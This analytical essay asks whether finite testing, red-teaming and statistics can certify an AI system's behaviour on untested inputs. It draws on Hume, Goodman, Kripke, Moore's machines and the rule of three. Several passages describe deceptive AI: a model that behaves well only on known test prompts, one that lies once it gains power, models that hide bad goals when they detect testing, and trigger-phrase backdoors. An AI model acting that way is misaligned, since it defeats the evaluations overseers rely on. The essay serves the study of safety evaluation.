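# Can a finite evaluator predict an AI system's behaviour in untested situations with certainty?

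## What would it mean to predict an AI system's behaviour with certainty?

AI companies test their systems before release, and the results help them decide whether to release a system and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes this process from the developer's side. The tests cover some situations, but the system will also be used in others, and the people responsible for it would like to know in advance what it will do there. How far they can predict this is partly a question for software engineering, statistics and mathematical logic, and an older form of the question belongs to philosophy.

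Whoever asks it is a *finite evaluator*: a person, team or program that can run only a limited number of tests and computations. An *untested situation* is an input or environment in which the evaluator has not observed the system. To *certify* a property is to establish that it holds in every case covered, with no exception left open. (That is stricter than the commercial sense of the word, in which a certificate often means only that a product passed a list of checks.)

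### What a language model computes

Many leading AI systems have a language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called *weights*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples and a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes its behaviour by hand. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies numbers together. The model's behaviour depends on those numbers, so an evaluator can learn very little about it by reading the program.

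When training ends, the weights stop changing and the model becomes a fixed mathematical function. It takes text, split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", the function might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over everything else. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The draw is the only random step, so if the software always takes the most probable token instead, the same input produces the same reply every time, apart from small rounding differences between computer chips.

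How hard it is to predict a model's behaviour depends a good deal on how specific the prediction is. Suppose a reply is 500 tokens long and each token had a probability of 0.99. The probability of that exact reply is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is under one per cent. Even someone who knew every probability the model assigns would probably fail to predict the exact wording, though they might be nearly sure that the model will refuse the request.

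An *agent* is a model of this kind acting in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and produces text. Software called *scaffolding* treats some of that text as a command (open this web page, run this program, send this email), carries it out, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. By the fiftieth step, the input contains the results of the previous forty-nine, including any text that strangers wrote on the web pages the agent opened. Predicting the agent's behaviour therefore also requires predicting part of its surroundings.

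What counts as "the system" also matters. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. If the developer swaps a filter or adds a tool, the weights may stay the same, but any earlier certification was for the old combination.

### How evaluators examine a system

The basic tool is the *evaluation*, or test. Anthropic reduces a safety evaluation to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" People have to choose the input and decide what the right thing is. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. Finding a failure shows that it exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, because they aren't searching for failures.

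Evaluators also differ in how much access they have to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines *black-box* access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, and the ability to train the model further. Some forms of access fall between the two, such as seeing the probabilities from which the software draws each token. The paper uses a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for background material such as training data, documentation and source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code as part of white-box access. This difference matters little for language models, because so little of their behaviour is specified in the code.

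The same paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, points out that AI systems are easier to test repeatedly than people are. An auditor who suspects a firm's human recruiters of bias cannot give them the same application a thousand times, but can do so with an AI system. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is plausible for the exact inputs the auditor submitted, provided that the system tested is the one put into use and allowing for randomness in its outputs. The guarantee does not cover inputs the auditor never submitted, which are the ones at issue here.

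*Deployment* is real use of a system after testing, including use inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sealed-off environments from internal deployment, where employees use a model for practical work, and from external deployment to everyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had produced failures that existing tests had not captured, and that the company had paused access.

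The *input distribution* is how often each kind of situation arises, and it differs between testing and deployment. Trick questions may make up half of a test set but only one in a million real messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, standard safety tests capture only a skewed sample of what users type.

### Three things one might want to predict

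Imagine a company that runs an agent to answer customers' email and gives it access to a shared drive. Its managers worry about deleted files. They could want to know any of these:

- whether the agent will delete the invoices folder when it receives this particular message, with the drive in this particular state;
- whether it is true that the agent never deletes a file without permission, whatever message arrives;
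- how often, over next month's email, it will delete a file without permission.

We call these the single act, the guarantee and the rate. Let x be a situation, b(x) the probability that the system shows the unwanted behaviour in x, and D(x) the share of x in the input distribution. The single act is what the system does in one named situation x. The guarantee is the statement that b(x) = 0 for every x in some stated set. The rate is the average of b(x) weighted by how often each situation comes up, r = Σ D(x) · b(x).

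A guarantee is the strongest of these. If it holds, the unwanted act will not occur in any situation in the set, so its rate is zero for every input distribution over that set. A low rate under one distribution does not ensure a low rate under another. An agent that deletes the folder in one in a million cases may still do so every time it receives a particular rare message. If an outsider discovers that message and sends it often, the input distribution changes and the rate rises, even though the agent is the same.

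Whether a single act, a rate or a guarantee is hardest to establish depends on the system. Nobody can predict the next throw of an ordinary die, but everybody knows that it will not come up seven, and that over many throws about one in six will be a six. With a language model, the single act can be the easiest to predict. An evaluator may be able to find out what a model does with one input by running a copy on it, and still not know what it will do with the next.

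Writers on AI safety move easily between these targets, often for good reason, since a developer cares about all of them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* aims to establish how far one can trust a model "across every situation it might encounter", which is the language of guarantees. It later turns to whether the model would make the same decision in deployment as in a test, and then to how often it will misbehave in production. Evidence that bears on one target may be nearly worthless for another, and much of the disagreement over whether AI behaviour is "predictable" comes from people who have different targets in mind.

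A guarantee must also be stated precisely. "Never deletes a file without permission" leaves it unclear whether a customer who writes "please tidy up my account" has given permission to delete files. Before anyone can certify the guarantee, the company has to define what counts as permission and which messages and states of the drive "never" covers.

### Certainty and high confidence

Certainty, in the sense used here, requires the evaluator to have excluded every exception, while confidence comes in degrees. The gap between 99.9 per cent and 100 per cent is usually small for a single event, but it grows over many events. Dijkstra (1970) made this point about ordinary software in *Notes on Structured Programming*. He reasoned that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ, so p has to be "very, very close to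 1" for the program to have any real chance of being correct. Similarly, an agent that acts as intended at each step with a probability of 0.999 gets through a thousand steps without a lapse only about 37 per cent of the time, assuming that lapses are independent of one another. They probably are not, so the figure is an illustration and not an estimate.

Statements about rates often contain two probabilities. In "We are 99 per cent confident that the agent fails in fewer than one case in a thousand", the second half gives the failure rate, while the 99 per cent is how much the evaluator trusts the sample of cases behind the claim. Uncertainty about a probability is different from the probability itself. For example, one can be quite certain that a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six.

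Dijkstra observed that any trust in a computer's output starts with the belief that the hardware works properly. A proof about a function does not apply to a machine that fails to compute that function. So a fair demand for certainty assumes that the machine runs the function the evaluator thinks it runs.

### Why nobody can test everything

The most direct way to certify a system is to test every possible input, which is feasible for some devices. A controller with sixteen on/off switches, no memory and no element of chance has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible inputs. At a thousand tests a second, a tester can try them all in just over a minute. The tester can then certify the controller without examining its internals, because no untested situations remain.

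Dijkstra showed how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impractical. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine running a billion tests a second could finish this particular set in about seven months.

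Testing every input is not feasible for language models. With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is roughly a page and a half of English. A tester who had run a billion tests a second for the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years or 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ tests. That is enough to cover every five-token prompt, but less than 0.1% of six-token prompts.

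Leaving out the gibberish that no user will ever type, which is nearly all of those prompts, would still leave too many to test. If only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts of that length would remain. Current models also accept inputs hundreds of times longer, and an agent's input includes files and web pages that nobody has written yet. Because the software draws tokens at random, running a prompt once does not show every response the system could give to it.

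An AI system will meet only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, but evaluators want a guarantee that covers all of them because they do not know which ones it will meet. Dijkstra made the same point about a multiplier, which will perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its working life. People still want every one of them to be right, because they do not know in advance which few they will need. An evaluator who knew exactly which situations were coming could test only those.

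OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that it is not possible to test a model in every possible environment, and that the company relies on proxies, meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings. Casper and colleagues had already argued that outside auditors cannot completely understand a system from its inputs and outputs alone, because there are too many possible inputs, so they have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant.

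The count rules out only one method, enumeration. It leaves open whether an evaluator could know by other means what a system does on untested inputs. Dijkstra thought an evaluator could establish that a program was correct, but only by taking its internal structure into account. It is much less clear whether anything like that is possible for a network whose weights no human wrote.

There are three questions. The first, about a single act, is whether a finite evaluator can predict what the system will do in one named situation, and what the evaluator would need to have seen. The second, about a guarantee, is whether any finite amount of testing, inspection or proof can establish that a system never does X in any situation the claim covers. The third, about failure rates, is how low a rate a limited number of tests can establish, and whether that rate still holds under the input distribution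 of real use.

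## Can a finite set of tests settle the cases that were not tested?

Test results alone cannot settle the untested cases. Any finite record of good behaviour is consistent with a system that will keep behaving well and with others that will not, and more tests rule out only some of those others. The conclusions an evaluator can draw about untested situations therefore depend on what else the evaluator knows about the system, which can matter far more than the number of tests. A billion tests may settle only the cases tested unless the evaluator also knows the right background fact about the system, in which case three tests can be enough to settle infinitely many.

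### Many systems behind one record

Suppose an evaluator tests a device that takes in a number and gives out a number. It returns 1 for 1, 2 for 2 and 3 for 3. The obvious guess is that it computes f(x) = x. But consider

g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

At each tested point one of the brackets is zero, so g gives the same three answers as f. At x = 4, f gives 4 and g gives 4 + 3 · 2 · 1 = 10.

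A test at 4 would distinguish f from g, but it would not settle the output at 5. The function x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) matches f at 1, 2, 3 and 4 but gives 29 at 5, where f gives 5. The results at 1, 2 and 3 do not narrow the range of possible outputs at 4. If we multiply the extra term in g, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), by a constant c, the outputs at 1, 2 and 3 stay the same and the output at 4 becomes 4 + 6c. Setting c to 166 makes it 1,000, and we can get any other number by choosing a different c.

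A programmer could store the list of prompts that the evaluator used and write a few lines of code that send any prompt on the list to a well-behaved language model and every other prompt to a badly behaved one. The evaluator would see only good behaviour. Picking the tests at random, or choosing each one based on earlier answers, does not help, because this system gives the same answers as the well-behaved model at every step and so leads the evaluator to the same next test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) states the general result that, if nothing restricts what the model might be, another model matches any finite record of tests and differs arbitrarily on everything else.

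This is the *indistinguishability argument*. It applies to guarantees and to single acts in situations the evaluator has not tried. It shows that rival systems are possible, which is enough to rule out certainty, but not that they are likely.

### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

David Hume made this argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He asked what reasoning leads people to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves did. He argued that it cannot be logical proof, because a loaf that looks the same but does not nourish involves no contradiction. It cannot be reasoning from experience either, because all such reasoning already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from custom, and he did not want people to give it up.

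Hume worried partly that nature might change, so that the hidden properties of bread could alter while its appearance stayed the same. This worry applies less to a model with fixed weights, as long as the hardware keeps working, though expecting that it will is itself the kind of inference Hume questioned. The black-box evaluator's problem is not knowing which function those weights compute.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives a closer parallel to this case, using an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that the emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies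 that they are blue. The second can be true without any emerald changing colour, because the unexamined ones would have been blue all along, just as g always gave 10 at x = 4.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts from, so this can't show that "grue" is more artificial than "green". In English, "grue" means green if examined before time t and blue otherwise, and "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" the artificial word. Goodman proposed that people may project a predicate, or extend it to unexamined cases, if it has a long record of successful use, as "green" does. That may be a fair account of human practice, but it is less reassuring about a neural network, because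 the record belongs to human words and nobody has shown that a network sorts its inputs the way those words do.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to write the series "add 2". His teacher has checked his work only up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, and insists he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke built on this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined "quus", an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When this person works out 68 + 57, a sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer and not 5, since all the person's past sums fit both operations.

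Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant "plus" all along, which goes beyond asking what they will write. He does not accept how they are disposed to answer as that fact, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a mistake departs from what they meant. Kripke also noted that a real machine is finite and can break down, and that whether an output counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

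Which rule a model is following mostly doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict its output. If the model prints 125, it does so whatever rule we say it was following. The rule matters when a guarantee uses a word such as "permission". "It has learned never to delete files without permission" attributes a rule to the system, but the examples the system has got right are consistent with many rules.

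### Arvan's case against safety testing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has used these arguments against the testing of language models. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) presented a proof from his paper in the journal *AI & Society* to readers of Scientific American. He concluded that "alignment", guiding AI behaviour by human values, is futile.

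He begins by noting that researchers can test only a tiny subset of the prompts and situations that a model might meet. He calls the number of prompts uncountable. It is countable in the mathematical sense, since prompts are finite strings of tokens, but this does not affect his argument. He then compares two functions that a model might have learned: telling humans the truth, and telling humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lying in pursuit of its own goals. All the data up to that moment fit both functions. The date has since passed without any language model taking power, but the argument works equally well with a later date.

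This example is less contrived than grue, because gaining power could easily affect what a system with goals does, whereas an emerald's colour, as far as anyone knows, has nothing to do with whether somebody has looked at it. Gaining power is also a *trigger*, a feature of the situation that switches behaviour, that testers cannot safely produce. They won't give a model real control of critical infrastructure to find out what happens, so they simulate the situation and hope that the result carries over. Arvan adds that models know when they are being tested, and that the best strategy for a model with bad goals is to hide them. If he is right, we should expect good and bad models alike to behave well in tests, and more tests would hardly help to tell them apart.

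He applies the same reasoning to interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent and do. Researchers also observe those computations on a finite set of inputs, so their findings fit more than one account of what the model has learned. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument because, unlike a list of past outputs, the weights fix the output probabilities for every input, tested or not. Someone who has the weights still has to work out what those probabilities are.

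In the journal paper he goes further and claims that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence has come in, because for every aligned function that fits the data there are infinitely many misaligned ones. But there are also infinitely many harmless variants, such as a function that tells the truth until some date and then tells the truth in rhyme. Comparing infinite collections does not yield a probability unless one specifies how much weight each function gets.

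Suppose a system gives either a safe or an unsafe response to each of N inputs, so that there are 2ᴺ possible systems. If an evaluator tests n inputs and every response is safe, 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ possible systems remain, and only one of them is safe on every input. If the remaining systems are all equally likely, alignment looks hopelessly improbable. But under the same assumption, there is an even chance that the next response will be unsafe, however many inputs were tested. A model that had refused a million requests for bomb-making instructions would be as likely to grant the next one as to refuse it. In practice, models do much better than chance on test questions held back from training, which they could not do if all functions consistent with the training data were equally likely. Equal weighting is therefore wrong, and it cannot be used to show that alignment is improbable. Testing still cannot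 deliver certainty, because systems that are unsafe on untested inputs remain possible.

### Bridges and people

An obvious objection is that if this argument rules out trusting AI systems, it also rules out trusting bridges and colleagues, so it must contain a mistake. When a bridge has carried lorries for forty years, its record fits "carries lorries" and also "carries lorries until noon next Tuesday". A colleague's honesty so far fits "honest" and also "honest until enough money is at stake".

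The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the argument singles out AI. It also raises a problem for Arvan's own remedy. He proposes to control language models the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is a finite record of past cases, which is also consistent with deterrence working only until the machines are strong enough. He could reply that the police do not need to predict a crime to respond to one. That is true of correction after the fact, but relying on deterrence means predicting how someone will react to a threat.

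The objection does not show that trust in AI systems is as well founded as trust in bridges. People trust a bridge for more than its record. Engineers know how steel carries a load, roughly how it fatigues, and that no mechanism in the bridge would make it behave differently after a certain date. We trust colleagues partly because we understand human motives and are built much as they are. All of this knowledge rests on induction, so Hume would not count it as certain, but it adds a great deal of evidence to the record and rules out most of the peculiar alternatives that would also fit that record. Whether anyone has comparable knowledge of neural networks is an empirical question.

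### Assumptions that make a few tests enough

In the numerical example, the missing knowledge can be a single fact, such as that the device computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 (one with no power of x higher than x²). Three tests then determine its output everywhere. If two such polynomials agree at three points, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is zero at those points. Such a polynomial has at most two zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials are the same. The limit on degree rules out the rival g, which contains x³. In general, d + 1 tests determine a polynomial of degree at most d.

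The certainty here comes from the assumption. If the device computes g, an evaluator who assumes degree 2 will be certain that the answer is 4 and will be wrong. The evaluator could not have detected the error from the three results.

A weaker assumption limits how fast the output can change. Suppose that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance, where L is a fixed number called a Lipschitz constant. If L = 2 and the device returned 3 for the input 3, then its output for 4 lies between 1 and 5. This rules out g, whose output rises from 3 to 10 between those inputs. The evaluator gets a firm bound on the output for 4, though not its exact value, and tests at inputs closer to 4 give tighter bounds.

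This method works well when the input is one number. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator wants a test within 0.05 of every possible input. Ten tests are enough, placed at the middles of ten equal intervals. If the input is a pair of numbers, each from 0 to 1, the same standard for each number requires 10² = 100 tests, one at the middle of each of 100 equal cells. Ten numbers require 10¹⁰ tests, and a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which consists of 784 numbers, would require 10⁷⁸⁴. Rearranging the tests cannot reduce these totals, because with fewer tests at least one cell contains none, and the output can rise and fall inside that cell without breaking the speed limit.

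Crash testing depends on another kind of assumption. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ask why regulators can learn so much from crashing a few cars. American standards call for a crash at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), and the European programme uses 50 km/h. By Newton's second law, force is mass times acceleration, so the same car stopping from a lower speed undergoes a smaller force, and a car that withstands the test should withstand crashes at every lower speed. This inference also assumes that a structure which survives a large force will survive a smaller one. That can fail for some parts, such as an airbag that inflates only above a threshold, but the engineers know about this exception because they set the threshold.

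The paper argues that deep learning has no theory of this sort. Its example is a chatbot toy that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests from children. A regulator writes a benchmark in which, by accident, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model that has learned only to refuse requests containing "help" gets full marks, but it would tell a child how to build a bomb if the child left the word out. Real networks have learned similar rules. Some answered "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and others labelled every sports picture as tennis.

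Stanovsky and colleagues conclude from this that it is currently impossible to know whether any benchmark, whatever its size, indicates future behaviour. That is too strong, because half a dozen extra requests would expose the "help" rule, and testers can use a random sample of real requests to estimate the failure rate on similar ones, whatever rule the model has learned. But they are right that a benchmark can't guarantee future behaviour, since testers can check only for the shortcuts they think of, and the model may have found a different one.

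No known ordering of a language model's prompts works as speed does in a crash test, so a model that refuses the most elaborate trick prompt may still comply with a plainer one. A limit on how fast behaviour changes is also hard to justify, because a good agent must respond in opposite ways to "You may not delete the invoices" and "You may now delete the invoices", which differ by one letter. An image classifier's output can also change when it should not, since pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter the label.

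### Moore's machines and the combination lock

So far each test has been a separate input. Many systems also have memory, so a rival system can match the original on every test and still differ in internal states the tests never reach. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied this case in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input symbol determine the next state, and the experimenter sees only the outputs.

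Moore proved that for any such machine and any experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have produced the same results, but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original. For example, if the experiment lasted a thousand steps, a machine with enough additional states could use them to count to a thousand while imitating the original, and then behave differently.

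A machine needs states to count its inputs, so if the number of states has a known limit, a finite set of tests can settle the untested cases. Moore showed that an experimenter who knows the number of states can identify the machine with a finite experiment, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and that no two of its states behave alike. A similar result applies to checking a machine against a specification that is itself written as a machine. If each has at most n states, and they give the same outputs from their starting states on every input sequence of up to 2n − 1 symbols, they will also give the same outputs on every longer sequence.

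However, this may take a very large number of tests. Moore gave the example of a combination lock. Suppose a lock has ten symbols and opens when the last six entered match its code. It needs only seven states, one for each number of correct symbols entered in a row, from zero to six. Until someone enters the right code, it behaves exactly like a box that never opens. There are 10⁶ possible codes, and an evaluator has to try all of them to be sure that the box never opens. Overlapping the codes reduces the work from six million key presses to about a million, but every code must still appear. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of states, because each added state allows the code to be one symbol longer, which multiplies the number of possible codes by ten. With six more states, the lock can have a twelve-symbol code and 10¹² possibilities.

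A language model can contain the equivalent of such a lock, with a phrase as the code. If the phrase is six tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ candidates. The model's number of states has a known limit because it can take in only so much text at once. But that limit doesn't make it practical to test every prompt, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens.

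### When certification from tests is possible

The paper by Wu and colleagues marks out both sides of this boundary with theorems. On the favourable side are failure rates. If the evaluator draws test cases at random from the distribution that the system will face, the average result estimates the system's average performance there, and this needs no assumption at all about how the system works. (The authors call this certification. In the stricter sense used here it is a statement of high confidence, with a margin of error.)

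They then consider a system that must work in m environments, each with its own input distribution. If the environments have no inputs in common, the evaluator needs on the order of m/ε² tests to estimate every error rate to within ε. In the proof, the model's error rate in each environment is slightly above or slightly below one half, independently of the others, so tests in one environment give no information about the rest. Finding only the highest error rate is no easier, because any of the environments might have it.

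If the environments overlap, one pool of tests can serve all of them. The evaluator draws inputs from a single mixed distribution q and reweights the results for each environment p, so that an input twice as common in p as in q counts double. The method works well when the weights stay moderate. The paper's measure of how far they are from 1 is the average over q of (p/q − 1)², which is zero when p and q are identical. V is the largest value of this measure across the environments when q is chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. The number of tests needed is then on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the chance of error that the evaluator will accept.

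The saving can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 environments, each drawing evenly from a different half of the same pool of inputs, and q is uniform over the whole pool. Every weight is then 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. With ε = δ = 0.05 and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 8,000 tests, compared with 400,000 for environments that share no inputs. The method also extends to some infinite families of environments, by replacing each environment with a near neighbour from a finite list.

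All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the full set of environments before testing begins, which is difficult for an AI product on general release.

The results on guarantees are unfavourable. The authors consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates with n on/off inputs and one on/off output. An output of 1 means that the system fails on that combination of inputs. The evaluator may query the circuit on any combination, knows that it has at most s gates, and wants to estimate the number of failing combinations to within M. They prove that no method succeeds for every such circuit with probability at least two thirds if the number of queries T satisfies T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻².

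To prove this, we read each setting of the switches as a binary number and toss a coin to choose the circuit. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive numbers. The second circuit only has to check whether the input is in the block, which takes a modest number of gates. With so few queries, the chance of hitting the block is at most one quarter. If the queries miss it, the evaluator sees no failures with either circuit, so any number it reports is off by more than M for one of them. The evaluator is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than one third.

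Forty switches allow about 1.1 × 10¹² inputs, and 137 million queries are not enough to tell whether a circuit has no failures or 2,001 of them (M = 1,000). Because 2,001 failures in 1.1 × 10¹² inputs is a rate of about two in a billion, a few thousand random tests would correctly show that the rate is very low, but they cannot establish that it is zero.

Knowing that a circuit is small is much less useful than knowing that a polynomial has a low degree, because a small circuit can still fail on a tiny, arbitrary set of inputs. Wu and colleagues contrast this with parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of switches in a particular subset are on. A parity function that is not always 0 outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs. If an output of 1 is a failure, twenty random tests will miss every failure with a probability of about one in a million. An evaluator can reach certainty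 by turning on one switch at a time. Each test shows whether that switch is in the subset, so n tests, one for each switch, determine the whole function.

The paper predicts similar impossibility results for neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models, but does not prove them. Even if proved, such a result would concern the whole set of networks of a given size. Training produces only some of these, and perhaps seldom produces ones that fail on just a few inputs.

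### Does training favour the simple function?

People who trust a tested model often assume, roughly, that training tends to find simple functions and that f is simpler than g. This assumption gives some reason to doubt that training would produce the model that tells the truth until a certain midnight, because that function adds a clause to "tell the truth" and is therefore less simple.

The same preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong function. "Refuse if the request contains 'help'" is a far simpler rule than "refuse if the request is dangerous", so where the training data do not separate the two, we should expect a learner biased towards simplicity to learn the first. It may do so even where the data do separate them. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a mathematical theory of learning which predicts that training can sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate solution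 over an accurate but more complex one. The paper argues that this is a danger when the target is as complicated as human values, because many training datasets may then lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives.

A preference of this kind changes the relative odds of f and g but rules out neither. To rule out g, the evaluator needs a fact about the particular system that restricts the possibilities, as "degree at most 2" did for the polynomial. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that people will be able to anticipate a system's responses to novel inputs only if they understand how the system as a whole is functionally organised. Nobody has yet stated a comparable fact about how a large language model is organised.

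## How rare a failure can testing and red-teaming rule out?

Tests can set an upper limit on a system's failure rate, but they cannot show that the rate is zero. How low that limit can be depends on the number of tests and on whether they resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability r each time someone uses it. An evaluator runs N tests, each drawn independently from the input distribution of real use, and sees no failure. Each test passes with probability 1 − r, so the probability that all N pass is (1 − r)ᴺ, which is very close to e⁻ʳᴺ for small r.

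Suppose we call a clean record surprising if its chance, e⁻ʳᴺ, is below 5 per cent. Setting e⁻ʳᴺ = 0.05 gives rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so a clean record would be surprising if r were above about 3/N. This is the *rule of three*: if N independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is below about 10 per cent.

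The 95 per cent describes the method's reliability. If the true failure rate were 3/N or higher, all N tests would pass at most one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/N, because that chance also depends on how plausible different rates were before the tests.

If all N tests pass, the ceiling on the failure rate is 3/N at 95 per cent confidence, 4.6/N at 99 per cent and 6.9/N at 99.9 per cent. If one test fails, the 95 per cent ceiling rises to about 4.7/N. Making the ceiling ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, does the same calculation in reverse. If one test in a thousand contains the input that sets off a failure, an evaluator needs 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once.

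These ceilings are high for a widely used AI system. Three million clean tests leave open a failure rate of one in a million, which at a billion uses a day is up to 1,000 failures a day. That is probably tolerable if each failure is a bad recipe, but it is not if each one deletes a company's database. Lowering the ceiling to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

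### What the rule assumes about the tests

The rule uses the number of independent tests, which can easily be smaller than the total. An evaluator may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one scenario than from the first.

Independence can also fail because developers use the test results during training. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem about the report Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide further training. nostalgebraist infers, though the report does not state this, that Anthropic continues until a snapshot passes enough of the tests and then releases it. If so, any model it releases will have passed, and we learn much less from the pass.

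A developer who picks the snapshot with the best test results may be picking a lucky one. A snapshot with a true failure rate of 3/N has a 5 per cent chance of passing N tests without a failure. If a developer has twenty such snapshots, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the effect of luck is probably smaller. Training towards the tests adds a second problem, because the model may learn to pass them without learning the behaviour they are meant to measure. Developers can avoid both problems by holding back a set of tests, using it once at the end and not training on the result.

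Nobody can read three million transcripts, so another AI model usually grades them. If the grader misses a third of the failures, the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3/N to 4.5/N. If it wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand, three million tests produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's November 2026 post on safety evaluations recommends comparing AI graders with human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty.

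Much of that post concerns what to count as a failure. Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, not how skilled it is. Refusal rate is a poor measure of this. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test of refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without support, which Anthropic regards as a failure in itself. So a test with a very large N and no recorded failures can still put a ceiling on the rate of something other than harmful behaviour. Results also shift with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and in what order the options appear, so a score can partly reflect the design of the test.

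As Ryan reports, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually over a conversation, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A million single-message tests include no fifth messages, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for opening messages.

### Why testing cannot reach aircraft standards

Civil aviation faced this problem decades before language models existed. For failures that could bring down an airliner, engineers work to a target of about one per billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour). Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether testing could show that software meets such a target. A system that fails at exactly that rate runs for an average of 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first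 failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the target takes three times as long without a failure, which is about 34 years even with ten thousand copies running side by side.

Butler and Finelli also examined possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the intervals between failures, which lengthen as programmers fix errors, but they found that this too needs far too much testing. Another is redundancy, such as having separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in 100 million, and neither version needs more than ordinary testing.

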